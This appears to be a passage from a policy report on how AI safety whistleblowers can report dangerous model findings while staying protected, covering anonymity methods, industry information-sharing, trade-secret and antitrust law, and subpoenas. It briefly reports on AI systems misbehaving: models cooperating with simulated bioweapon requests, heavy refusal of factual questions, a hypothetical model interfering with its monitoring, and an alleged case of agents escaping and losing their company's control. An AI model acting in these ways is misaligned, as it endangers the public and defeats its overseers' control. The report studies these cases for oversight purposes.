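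The company can still work out how common the problem is. It subtracts the 20% false-report rate from the 28% who are recorded as answering yes, and divides the result by the 80% of answers that the computer would have left alone:

(28% − 20%) ÷ 80% = 10%

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tried this in a telephone survey that asked 2,245 workers at a clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh about harassment by their supervisors. For a randomly chosen group, the system recorded about 20% of answers as complaints regardless of what the worker said. After correcting for these automatic complaints, the researchers estimated that 7.7% of this group reported sexual harassment, compared with 1.8% of workers asked directly. Reports of physical harassment rose from 1.5% to 5.7%, and reports of threats from 9.9% to almost 14%.

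This is much stronger evidence that deniability encourages people to speak up than anything in the reviewer trials. De-identification by leaving out the supervisor's name and the worker's team had only a weak effect.

The computer has to add the false answers. Older surveys asked people to roll a die in private and say yes if it landed on certain numbers, whatever the truth. But frightened people often say no anyway, and once enough of them do this, a yes is incriminating again.

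The method's drawback is that the company can't trust any individual report. VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023), a summary by the same researchers, suggests mild responses, such as sending a manager on a training course. Firing someone would need further investigation.

For AI incidents, the bigger problem is that dangerous findings may be rare. If only one employee in 100 has something to report, the computer adds about 20 false reports to the real one, which hides the reporter very well but also hides the warning. Boudreau and colleagues reduce this problem by fixing the number of false reports in advance. If the computer has set exactly 20 answers to yes and 21 come back, at least one must be real. The researchers acknowledge that fixing the number gives people less protection if the data leak.

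The company would then know that somebody was worried, but not what about. Lena needs to explain which model she tested, what she asked it and why the answer was dangerous. A computer can change a no to a yes, but it can't easily invent 20 equally believable accounts of a nerve agent test, although a language model might manage it. Investigators would then waste time on imaginary dangers unless someone told them which accounts were false, in which case their behaviour could give away the real one.

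It may be more practical to add the noise to the investigation. Suppose that employees raise concerns about 10% of a company's safety tests. The company reruns all of those tests, plus a random 20% of the others. The arithmetic is the same as before, so when Lena's manager learns that his test is on the list, there is only a 36% chance that anybody complained about it. Divided equally among four people, that leaves a 9% chance that Lena did. If the model gives the same dangerous answer in the rerun, the company no longer has to rely on her report.

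This would work well for findings of dangerous capabilities, because a test can usually be repeated, but not for an accident such as an AI agent getting into other machines, where investigators need to know what happened on a particular night. It would also be expensive, since the company in this example would rerun 28% of its tests. An independent team would have to choose which tests to rerun, because otherwise the manager could ask why his was included.

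### Waiting for a second report

Lena might complain if she knew she would not be the only one. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposes letting a person give a complaint to a trusted intermediary, who passes it on only if a second person complains about the same individual. The article's main example is sexual harassment, but it also discusses corporate whistleblowing. Psst runs a "safe" on a similar principle, in which its lawyers look for insiders with matching concerns.

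An escrow removes the disadvantage of going first. If nobody else comes forward, the employer never learns that Lena complained. If somebody does, the two reports are more believable together, and the employer will find it harder to dismiss both people as troublemakers.

However, many problems have only one witness willing to speak. Boudreau and colleagues estimated that when one worker on a team reported threats, at least one other did too in 17% of cases. The figure was 14% for physical harassment and 8% for sexual harassment. An escrow that required a second complaint from the same team would have missed most of these cases.

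Lena's chances are somewhat better, because three other people saw the same result. Suppose each of them has a 20% chance of putting a report in the escrow, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, so her warning would stay in escrow about half the time.

A match would also make Lena easier to identify. If the manager learns that two of the four people reported, his suspicion of each rises from 25% to 50% before he reads either report. An escrow ensures that she does not report alone, but it does not conceal her identity in a group this small.

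Matching reports is also harder for AI incidents than for harassment, where two people who accuse the same manager will give the same name. Two people reporting the same AI problem might describe it differently. Lena might describe a nerve agent, while Omar describes an unexplained jump in chemistry scores. The intermediary would need enough technical knowledge to see that these were the same problem, or would have to ask every reporter for the model's name and the type of danger.

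Two matching reports may also prove less than they seem to. In *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, Pei and Strulovici (2019) model accusers' decisions and find that when the accused faces a severe punishment, each potential accuser is more likely to report if they expect others to. Reports that depend on one another like this can become almost uninformative. The model is about crimes against individuals, and a technical claim is easier to check than an accusation of abuse, but an intermediary should still rerun the test before treating two reports as independent confirmation.

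Escrow is probably most useful for problems that recur. If employees on five teams each saw a model interfere with its monitoring once and dismissed it as a glitch, an escrow could reveal the pattern without any of them having to raise the alarm alone.

Holding a report until others come forward is least useful when time is short. The parties can agree beforehand on any conditions for sending the report, so Lena could ask the intermediary to send hers the day before the model's release even if nobody else had come forward. The company would then have one day to repeat the test, and Lena would again be the only reporter among four people who knew.

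## What changes when reporters work for competing firms?

Reviewers are often rivals of the authors they judge. Arco suspected that the critical reviewer in *Solarex* had ties to a competitor, and the journal that published the CrossFit study belonged to a competitor of CrossFit. Journals accept this because rivals are often the best judges of a paper.

AI safety has the same difficulty because many of the people who could judge Lena's test results work for other frontier developers, which compete with her company for customers and staff. They would probably understand her report better than most officials, but her employer would have stronger reasons to keep it from them.

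### How an employee differs from a reviewer

When Tomas writes that Mara's statistics are weak, the opinion is his own, although journal rules limit what he can do with her manuscript. Lena believes the model is too dangerous to release, but she won't persuade many people without the prompts she used and the answers she got. Her company owns those, and her contract almost certainly requires her to keep them secret.

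Tomas's income seldom depends on Mara, whereas Lena's employer can dismiss her. A rival might be glad to hire a good researcher who has fallen out with her company. But only a handful of companies train frontier models, and managers at all of them may hesitate to hire someone who reported a previous employer.

Rivals may also learn from a report how Lena's company built the model. Suppose she explains that the model became good at laboratory work after the company trained it on 40,000 videos of experiments. A competitor could take this as a warning, or it could copy the method. Mara risked less because she meant to publish her method anyway and mainly needed to be first, whereas Lena's company may intend never to publish.

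Lena's employer may also suspect her of helping a competitor. California law voids most contracts that stop employees from joining competitors, so AI researchers can move freely between rivals. If Lena came from another frontier developer, or joins one six months after her report, her motives will look doubtful even if her report was entirely true. In August 2025, Elon Musk's xAI sued a former engineer for allegedly taking trade secrets while preparing to join OpenAI.

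Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, describes talks between AI companies and the evaluators who would work inside them. According to Reuters' sources, Anthropic and OpenAI worried that the evaluators could take secrets to rivals. Two ideas were to have company staff watch the evaluators and to forbid them to work at two companies at once.

An intermediary could ask reporters to declare their past employers and any job offers, as journals ask reviewers to declare conflicts of interest. A conflict need not disqualify a report, because an investigator can rerun a test whatever the reporter's motives. But the declaration would make the reporter easier to identify if it leaked.

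### One finding, three kinds of reader

Suppose Lena tests a newer model and finds that it gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. Her notes contain her prompts, the model's answers, the planned release date and her theory that the laboratory videos caused the problem. She could send them to a neutral body, such as a government institute that tests models but doesn't sell any. The finding might also reach a forum that rival companies read, or a rival's staff might test the model and discover the danger independently.

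| Detail | Neutral body | Forum of rivals | Rival's testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The kind of help the model gave | Needs it | Needs it | Find it themselves |
| Lena's prompts | Needs them to rerun the test | May need them to test other models | Write their own |
| The model's answers | Needs them to judge the danger | Doesn't need them | See them |
| The laboratory videos | Doesn't need to know | A hint would help others avoid the problem | Don't need to know, but may guess |
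| The release date | Needs it to know how fast to act | Doesn't need it | May guess it if they test before release |
| Lena's name | Useful for asking questions | Doesn't need it | There is no report from Lena |

The neutral body needs most of the notes, but it has no product to improve with them. It can confirm the danger without knowing about the videos, so Lena can leave out the secret her company most wants to keep from competitors. The company might still object that the institute's staff could later take jobs at a rival.

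The rivals in the forum have good reason to want the finding, since their own models may have the same weakness. The videos are the hardest detail to handle, because knowing about them would help other companies avoid the danger, but they would also learn how to make a model better at laboratory work. The forum could write that practical laboratory material seems to increase the risk, without describing the collection or where it came from. Competitors would still learn that somebody has built a model with this ability, which is useful if they were unsure whether it was possible.

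Removing the company's name would not hide its identity very well. If six companies belong to the forum, each of the other five can rule itself out and has a 20% chance of guessing the right one. If everyone knows that only two of the remaining companies have a model this strong, the chance rises to 50%. A rival that guessed correctly could warn the company's customers away or lobby for a rule that would delay the release. Rivals could also misuse the forum by exaggerating a danger so that everyone else slowed down to investigate it.

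### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

The rivals OpenAI and Anthropic tried the third arrangement in the summer of 2025. OpenAI ran its internal safety tests on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (OpenAI, 2025), and Anthropic tested several of OpenAI's models. Both companies relaxed some of the outside safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, and both published their results.

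The testers learned how the other company's models behaved, but not how the company had built them. All the models were already public, and OpenAI accessed Claude the same way outside software developers do. OpenAI found, for example, that Claude was worse than two of OpenAI's own models at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In tests of factual accuracy, Claude refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions.

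Anthropic got a result close to Lena's finding when OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated, with little resistance, with simulated requests to design biological weapons, according to The Decoder. This does not show that the models gave expert-level help, because a model can cooperate and still give useless instructions. OpenAI also cautioned that its own tests explored what models might attempt and did not estimate the likelihood of real-world harm.

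The public learned this without any employee having to complain about their own company, so there was no reporter to protect. But testing a model after its release can't stop the release. Lena's model is unreleased, so her company would have to give a competitor early access to test it. The testers would see its answers and could use them for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A contract could forbid this, and the company could limit the number of questions or have its own staff supervise the tests. It could also keep the training data and the model's internal files to itself.

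The two companies considered going further. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported on a possible agreement to test each other's models. Ehsan's (2026) second-hand account, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, adds that the companies had begun drafting contracts before they abandoned the deal for unknown reasons.

Ehsan suggests that trade secrets, distillation and legal liability could all discourage such a deal. If a rival warns a company in writing that its model is dangerous and the company releases it anyway, anyone who gets hurt can use the warning in court. A written report from an employee like Lena could be used the same way, which gives the company a reason to take her seriously but also a reason to wish she hadn't put her concerns in writing.

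### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, is the closest thing to a forum that rivals read. In March 2025, all its members signed an agreement to share safety information. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the sharing as voluntary and limited to member companies. The six pilot participants were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

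The members share three categories of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out:

- weaknesses in models, such as a new jailbreak or a way to corrupt training data
- threats to models, such as signs that a particular group is trying to break in
- capabilities of concern, such as the ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to act autonomously

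Lena's finding belongs in the third category. If her company shared it, the others could use it only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security, such as writing better tests, strengthening their safeguards or preparing for an incident. They could not use it to make their own models better at biology. Enforcing that limit may be difficult, because people who learn what went wrong in a rival's training run can't forget it when they plan their own.

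The agreement is between companies, so it does very little for an employee who disagrees with her employer. If Lena's manager decides that the result was a fluke, her company has nothing to share, and she has no right to share the result herself. If the company does share it, the purpose is to help other companies protect their models. Nobody at the Frontier Model Forum would review her company's decision to release its own model. The Forum also states that it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting.

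The agreement could still help Lena indirectly. If a rival shared a similar finding, hers would look less like a fluke. Her company could then investigate the problem because of the rival's finding, without anyone needing to ask who had complained.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that its members had shared collections of jailbreaks, security weaknesses and improved safety procedures. The Forum had also used the information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve good or harmful purposes. In May it said the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies.

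These accounts include no example of an improvement at a named company and no count of what members shared. They also leave open whether any company has told its rivals about a dangerous capability in its own unreleased model, which would be the hardest test of the agreement. The Forum could publish the number of reports in each category without helping an attacker, though it has good reason to keep a collection of jailbreaks secret.

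The Forum plans to invite other frontier companies to take part and is exploring ways to share information with governments. It also warns against sharing schemes in which taking part triggers a legal duty to report, because companies would then share less. That worry is reasonable, but the drawback is that five competitors could know about a dangerous model while the government did not.

The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch a second industry body to set safety standards by early 2027, without government oversight. If it accepted reports from employees, it would have the expertise to judge them, but Lena would have to trust a body that her employer had helped create.

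### Trade secrets and the exception for reporting

Under US law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. Lena's prompts, her results and the collection of videos could all qualify. A company can sue someone who reveals a trade secret without permission, and a court can order that person to stop and pay damages.

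The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity under federal and state trade-secret law if they reveal a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local official, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. They may also include the secret in a court filing made under seal. The immunity extends to contractors, so it would cover Omar.

Here is how it would probably apply to Lena:

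| What Lena does with her notes | Does the immunity cover her? |
|---|---|
| Gives them to California's Attorney General because the company skipped a safety check that it had publicly promised to make | Probably yes |
| Gives them to the Attorney General because the model is dangerous, without suspecting that anyone broke the law | Probably not |
| Gives them to a lawyer to find out whether her company is breaking the law | Probably yes |
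| Sends them to the EU's AI Office | Probably not. It is not a US authority |
| Sends them to a forum of AI companies | No |
| Shows them to a friend at a rival company | No |

The second row matters most for dangerous capability findings, because building a model that can help with a biological weapon may not break any law. SB 53's ban on retaliation fills part of this gap. Lena could argue that a trade-secret lawsuit was retaliation, but only after the company had sued her.

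The immunity is also limited to reports made to officials or lawyers, so it would not cover reports to an independent safety organisation modelled on a journal editor. The organisation could get around this by having lawyers handle the reports, as Psst does.

Immunity does not prevent a lawsuit. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents from its offices. He said he had given them to his lawyer to report unlawful practices. A federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case because the court did not yet have the facts needed to establish immunity, and ordered the employee to return the documents. Lena would be wise to speak to a lawyer before she copies anything, and to take no more than she needs. The act does not excuse anyone who breaks into a system to get the information.

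### Promises to keep quiet

A contract can restrict Lena even where trade-secret law does not. A non-disclosure term forbids her to reveal confidential information, and a non-disparagement term forbids her to criticise the company even if she reveals nothing secret. Kokotajlo risked his shares in OpenAI by refusing to agree to a non-disparagement term.

The immunity in the 2016 act refers to trade-secret law and does not mention contracts, so a company could try suing for breach of contract instead. Courts often refuse to enforce a contract that would stop someone from reporting a crime to the authorities. They have less reason to refuse when the report concerns a danger that no law forbids. Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements or lose the right to claim extra damages and legal fees from an employee they didn't notify, so Lena has probably at least signed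 a document that mentions it.

Peer reviewers also make promises, but narrower ones. Tomas agreed to keep Mara's manuscript confidential while he reviewed it. He made no promise about criticism, and he will not lose two million dollars if he criticises her.

### When does sharing become collusion?

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust, forbids rivals from making agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. US courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices, as automatically illegal. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition.

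If Lena reports to a neutral body, competition law is unlikely to matter, because no competitors have agreed on anything. The risk begins when companies talk to each other. Her company could probably lawfully tell a rival, "Our model helped with a biological weapon, and here is how to test yours." But if it adds, "We will wait until March to release ours if you do the same," the two companies may be agreeing to limit what they sell. A forum could avoid some of this risk, and protect a commercial secret, by leaving release dates out of its reports.

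In practice, company lawyers may not allow even the first conversation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that fear of competition law is a central reason AI companies don't cooperate more on safety. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had been cautious even in discussing how to spot distillation by foreign competitors, and had not discussed how to counter it. The two US competition agencies added to the uncertainty in late 2024 by withdrawing general guidelines in place since 2000. A company can ask the agencies for an opinion on a particular plan, but the answer often takes months.

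This evidence comes from people with a stake in the outcome. The organisation behind the Just Security article had drafted a legislative proposal on the subject and advised the sponsors of a bill, and the companies themselves have asked for protection. The six members of the Forum did find a way to exchange information that, by the Forum's account, complies with the law. A company may also find it more comfortable to cite legal concerns than to admit that it doesn't want to help a rival.

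In February 2026 the agencies asked for comments on new guidance. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged them to include safe harbours for AI safety, meaning clear descriptions of conduct the agencies would not challenge. Guidance would be quicker than legislation, but it would not stop private lawsuits or claims under state law.

### The 2026 safe harbour bill

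The bill that Just Security discusses, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would go further. It would let companies exchange information about certain AI risks in good faith without breaking competition law. These include the risk that a model could substantially help someone develop a biological weapon, so the bill would cover Lena's finding. It would also let companies agree to delay a model for safety reasons if they notified the Justice Department first.

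The bill has several safeguards. A company that received the finding could use it only for security purposes and would need internal controls to limit other uses. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove they had acted for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a listed risk, meaning that no more than an insubstantial part of their conduct had another aim. The information-sharing exemption would not cover exchanges of prices or costs. The Justice Department could also ask a court to stop cooperation that was likely to increase the risks overall.

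Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists no action since. If the bill passes, it will protect companies from competition claims but won't change the law on trade secrets, contracts or retaliation. It might help Lena if it made her company's lawyers more willing to share her finding, but not if her company wanted to hide it.

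The bill also faces a hostile climate, mainly because of the part about delays. A lawsuit filed in September accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of coordinating to slow AI development at the expense of paying subscribers (ABC15, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The same month, the head of the Federal Trade Commission questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an antitrust exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and Hanley and Rao called it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

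The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a politically mixed panel of competition experts whether agreements to slow the release of new capabilities needed special protection. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but thought guidance would help. One said that industries have long used safety as a cover for standards that reduce competition.

That history is a good argument against letting companies decide together when to release their products, but a weaker one against letting them warn each other about a biological weapon. Because the bill combines the two, opposition to coordinated delays could also block the protection for warnings.

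### The cybersecurity precedent

The bill copies its approach from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. A year before that law, the competition agencies had said that they did not consider antitrust a barrier to legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats. Companies still hesitated, and Congress gave them an explicit exemption.

The 2015 law would help an AI company warn its rivals about hackers trying to steal a model. It would not cover Lena's finding, because a model answering questions about biology is not a cyberattack.

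The law's future is also uncertain. It expired in September 2025, and Congress then revived it with a series of short extensions, according to the law firm Hunton. In August 2026 the Senate voted 90 to 6 for a package that would extend it until 11 December, while the House backed a much longer renewal in its defence bill, according to Bright Defense's *CISA 2015 Faces September 30 Expiration* (2026). The House later approved the December date as well, as Alger (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended*. In early December the protection therefore had only days left unless Congress renewed it again. A company that built its reporting arrangements around a similar exemption for AI could face the same uncertainty every few months.

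### Thirteen people and a letter

Employees of rival AI companies have spoken out together at least once without going through their employers. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees published the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind.

Seven of the 13 signatories gave their names, and six signed anonymously, including all four current OpenAI employees. The only current employee of one of the companies to sign by name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had previously worked at Anthropic. He said publicly that he had no particular concern about either employer that he wanted to raise.

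The letter asked AI companies to commit to not enforcing agreements that banned criticism about risks, and to giving staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. It also asked them to let staff raise concerns in public as long as trade secrets stayed protected, and not to retaliate against anyone who revealed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

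The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because they focus on illegal activity, while many AI risks were not yet regulated. The trade-secret immunity has the same weakness. SB 53 has since partly addressed this objection in California.

The letter resembles peer review more than Lena's report in one respect, which is that the signatories gave their own opinion of how companies treated their staff and did not have to reveal a test result or a training method. That made it much safer for people from competing companies to write together. It also made the anonymous signatures easier to protect, since almost anyone at OpenAI could have held those views. Readers could not check who the six anonymous signatories were, but this mattered little because the argument did not depend on what any of them had seen.

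A joint warning about a dangerous capability would be much riskier. Suppose Lena hears that Priya, who tests models for a rival, has also seen a model give expert-level help with a biological weapon. If they compare notes, each gives her employer's secrets to a competitor, and their employers could accuse both of misusing trade secrets. They would do better to go separately to the same government institute, or to a lawyer if they suspect a company has broken the law. Someone there could compare their results without showing either woman the other's notes.

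## Who could force an AI reporter's name into the open?

Suppose Lena and Priya go separately to a government institute, and each gives her name in confidence. Their names stay secret only as long as the institute can refuse to hand them over. A misconduct complaint or a court order can end a reviewer's anonymity, and either could also expose an AI reporter, whether a government institute, a non-profit or the reporter's own company holds the file.

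### "Somebody made this up"

Suppose Lena reports the nerve agent result in confidence to her company's compliance team. Her manager replies that the report is a malicious invention and wants to know who wrote it. He is entitled to defend himself, because a false accusation could end his career. He can usually do so without a name:

| What the manager says | Who needs the reporter's name to settle it? |
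|---|---|
| "The model never gave that answer" | Nobody. An investigator can read the test log or rerun the test |
| "The answer was harmless" | Nobody. A chemist can judge it |
| "I never told anyone to ignore it" | The investigator, though the manager may guess it from the accusation |
| "The writer wants my job" | The investigator, but not the manager |

The alleged order to ignore the result is the hardest part of the complaint to investigate without exposing Lena. If the manager gave that order only to her, he will recognise her as soon as he reads the accusation. An investigator could start with a general question about how he handled that month's chemistry results, and look for an email or meeting note that proves the order independently. If there is none, the investigator may have to drop that part of the complaint or expose her.

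The investigator could test the writer's motives by asking the manager to list people who might have a grudge against him, then privately checking whether Lena is on the list. But if he lists only Lena and the case closes the next day, he will conclude that she wrote the report. The investigator should therefore not let him see what effect the list had.

An honest mistake is no reason to name a reporter, but a lie can be. If the log shows that no such test took place and Lena forged the transcript, the company has good grounds to discipline her, and whoever decides the punishment will need to know who she is. An intermediary should explain this before it accepts a report. It should also check the facts itself before it calls a report a lie, because many accused managers would call a report malicious if that were enough to unmask the reporter.

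The manager could also sue the unknown writer for defamation and ask a court for the name. In *Krinsky v. Doe 6* (2008), a California appeals court held that a person who sues an anonymous internet critic for libel must produce enough evidence to support the claim before learning the critic's name. That case involved messages on a public forum, so a judge might treat a confidential report at work differently.

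### Article 16 of the EU directive

Under Article 16 of the EU Whistleblower Directive, only the authorised staff who receive or follow up a report may learn who made it, unless the reporter explicitly consents. The rule also covers any information that someone could use to work out the reporter's identity. If only four people saw the third run of a chemistry test, a mention of that run may need the same protection as Lena's name.

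The exception is for investigations by national authorities and for court proceedings, and only when EU or national law requires disclosure of the name and the disclosure is necessary and proportionate. One purpose mentioned in Article 16 is protecting the accused person's right to a defence. Lena's manager might therefore get her name if he were on trial, but not by complaining to the compliance team.

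The reporter must normally get a warning before the disclosure, and an authority that gives the warning must explain the reasons for the disclosure in writing. The authority can skip the warning if it would jeopardise the investigation or the court case. A warning gives Lena time to find a lawyer and perhaps challenge the disclosure, but it does not let her block it.

Article 16 is stricter than the medical journal editors' rule, which allows disclosure on an allegation alone. But "necessary and proportionate" gives the judge a lot of discretion, so a reporter can't know in advance whether a court will order disclosure.

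The directive also requires EU countries to penalise people who unlawfully reveal a reporter's identity and reporters who knowingly give false information. It protects anonymous reporters from retaliation if they are later identified, provided they had reasonable grounds to believe that their reports were true.

### Good faith and reasonable cause in California

SB 53 has no equivalent of Article 16, and it applies two tests to a reporter's belief. A covered employee may use the company's anonymous channel if she believes "in good faith" that there is a danger, meaning she is sincere. To be protected from retaliation, she needs "reasonable cause" to believe it, meaning a sensible person with the same information could have reached the same conclusion.

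The Institute for Law & AI points out that some people will pass the first test and fail the second. If the company finds out who they are and fires them, they have no claim under SB 53's retaliation rule. Here is how the tests would probably apply to Lena:

| What Lena did | May she use the channel? | Does SB 53 protect her if her name comes out? |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the test three times and had a chemist confirm the danger | Yes | Yes |
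| Saw one alarming answer and reported it at once | Yes | Unclear. It depends on what a sensible tester would have thought |
| Sincerely mistook a recipe for floor cleaner for a nerve agent | Yes | Probably not |
| Invented the result to delay her manager's project | No | No |

A company that wants to punish Lena therefore only needs to argue that she was sincere but unreasonable, which is much easier than showing that she lied. Anonymity matters most to honest people with weak evidence, because they may have no other protection. A safety team should want to hear from them, since a dangerous capability may first appear as a single odd result.

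The legislature could close the gap by protecting everyone entitled to use the channel. This would also protect some people who file careless reports, but an investigator can dismiss a careless report in an afternoon.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A company can also investigate how the information got out without examining whether the warning was true. In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had brought in to examine the Hugging Face incident.

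OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers thought they were, and wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that one of the three had been OpenAI's point of contact with METR and another outside evaluator. Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right.

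The three were working under their own names, so nobody had to unmask them. But a company investigating mishandled information would search the same messages and access records as one hunting for a reporter, and it could do so without mentioning the report. SB 53 might not help someone who had confided in an outside evaluator, because it doesn't list evaluators as recipients.

### Families sue the company

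Now suppose Lena's company releases the model, and a man uses its instructions to attack a railway station with a nerve agent. The victims' families sue the company and demand every internal safety report about the model, with the writers' names. Lena's confidential report had reached the compliance team two months before the release, and she had sent a copy to a non-profit.

A judge could put the same questions to each copy that judges have asked about journal reviews:

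| Question | The company's copy | The non-profit's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Is it relevant? | Yes. It shows that the company was warned | Less so, unless the non-profit passed the warning on |
| How much do the families need it? | A great deal, if they have to prove what the company knew | Much less, if they can get the company's copy |
| Could they learn the same thing elsewhere? | Probably not | Yes, from the company |
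| What harm would disclosure do? | Other employees may stop reporting | Other employees may stop trusting the non-profit |
| Is the holder a stranger to the lawsuit? | No, it is the defendant | Yes |

Under this test, the reviewer cases offer little support for keeping the report itself from the families if they ask the company for its copy. Lena's company is the defendant, unlike the *New England Journal of Medicine* in the Pfizer case. It also received her report, whereas Pfizer had never seen the reviews it was asking for.

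A lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, which lasted about two and a half days in July 2026, already raises a similar issue. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards. The Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped, and that the company has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state still has to prove its case. If an engineer had reported those signs at the time, the report could be among the state's best evidence.

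### Showing the report without the name

The best reply is that a court can use the report without knowing who wrote it. The families need to show that the company received a warning two months before the release, and the report's date and text prove that. The company could black out Lena's name and hand over the rest.

An unsigned report works best when the families use it to prove that the company had notice of the danger. Using it to prove that the danger was real is harder, because the company can object that nobody is available for questioning. The families could get around this objection by having an expert rerun the test, if the company still has that version of the model.

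If the name does matter, a judge can issue a protective order that lets only the lawyers on each side see it. Lena's compliance team already knows her name, and the families have no reason to hurt her. She fears her manager, whom the company's lawyers will want to interview about her report. The order would therefore have to forbid the company's own lawyers from telling him, which would be unusual.

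Redaction also has limits. Even with the name blacked out, the manager may recognise a report that only four people could have written. If he testifies that he investigated the result thoroughly, the families will want to question the person who says he dismissed it. Lena's identity would then be part of the evidence, and a judge would probably order the company to reveal it.

The court also has to trust whoever redacts the documents, and a company can black out an embarrassing paragraph as easily as a name. The California Attorney General complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. A judge can guard against abuse by reading the originals in private, as the Illinois judges did with *JAMA*'s emails.

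An anonymous report is safer from a subpoena than a confidential one, because a company can't hand over a name it never had. A court could still demand login records from the provider of the reporting software. OpenAI's promise that it can't see the metadata doesn't cover what the provider can see.

### When the company wants the name

The non-profit has strong arguments against the families, but others might also want its file. Suppose the non-profit publishes a warning that quotes two of Lena's prompts. Her company sues the unknown source for revealing trade secrets and subpoenas the non-profit for the name.

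The company now mainly needs the name and may be unable to get it anywhere else. Arco had only a rumour to support its demand, whereas this company can point to its own prompts in print. The non-profit is still not a party to the lawsuit, but that may be the only part of the test clearly in its favour. A protective order would not help much, because the company wants the name so it can sue the reporter. The non-profit would have been much safer if it had not published the prompts.

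If lawyers held the file, as they do at Psst, attorney-client privilege would protect much of what Lena tells them to get legal advice. But American courts don't usually treat a client's name as privileged, so a lawyer might not always be able to keep hers secret.

The California Attorney General has a better legal basis for refusing. Section 1041 of the state's Evidence Code lets a public body withhold the name of someone who confidentially reported a suspected breach of the law, if the need for secrecy outweighs the need for disclosure. The American Physical Society asked for this kind of qualified privilege in *Solarex* and didn't get it. The Section 1041 privilege belongs to the state, so Lena could not insist that the Attorney General use it. It also might not apply if she reported a danger that broke no law.

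A government agency would be harder to refuse than a private company. American courts generally enforce an agency's demand if the agency has the authority to investigate, the information is relevant and the burden is reasonable. The University of Pennsylvania had to hand over tenure files on similar reasoning. A non-profit could ask the agency to accept copies without names, but it would have much less to bargain with than it had against the families.

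### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025, during its lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed two non-profits that had criticised it: Encode, which had worked on SB 53, and The Midas Project, a watchdog group. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that OpenAI wanted all of The Midas Project's communications with journalists, lawmakers, other advocacy groups and former OpenAI employees.

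A sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Encode's Nathan Calvin. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*, Calvin said it sought his private texts and emails with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. He called the subpoena intimidation, and said that Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to it. OpenAI's Jason Kwon replied that the company was looking for conflicts of interest or ties to competitors, and that delivery by a sheriff was standard.

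These were requests for messages, not for a list of people who had reported safety concerns. But if a former employee had emailed either group about a dangerous model, the request would have covered the email and the sender's name, even though the lawsuit was about something else.

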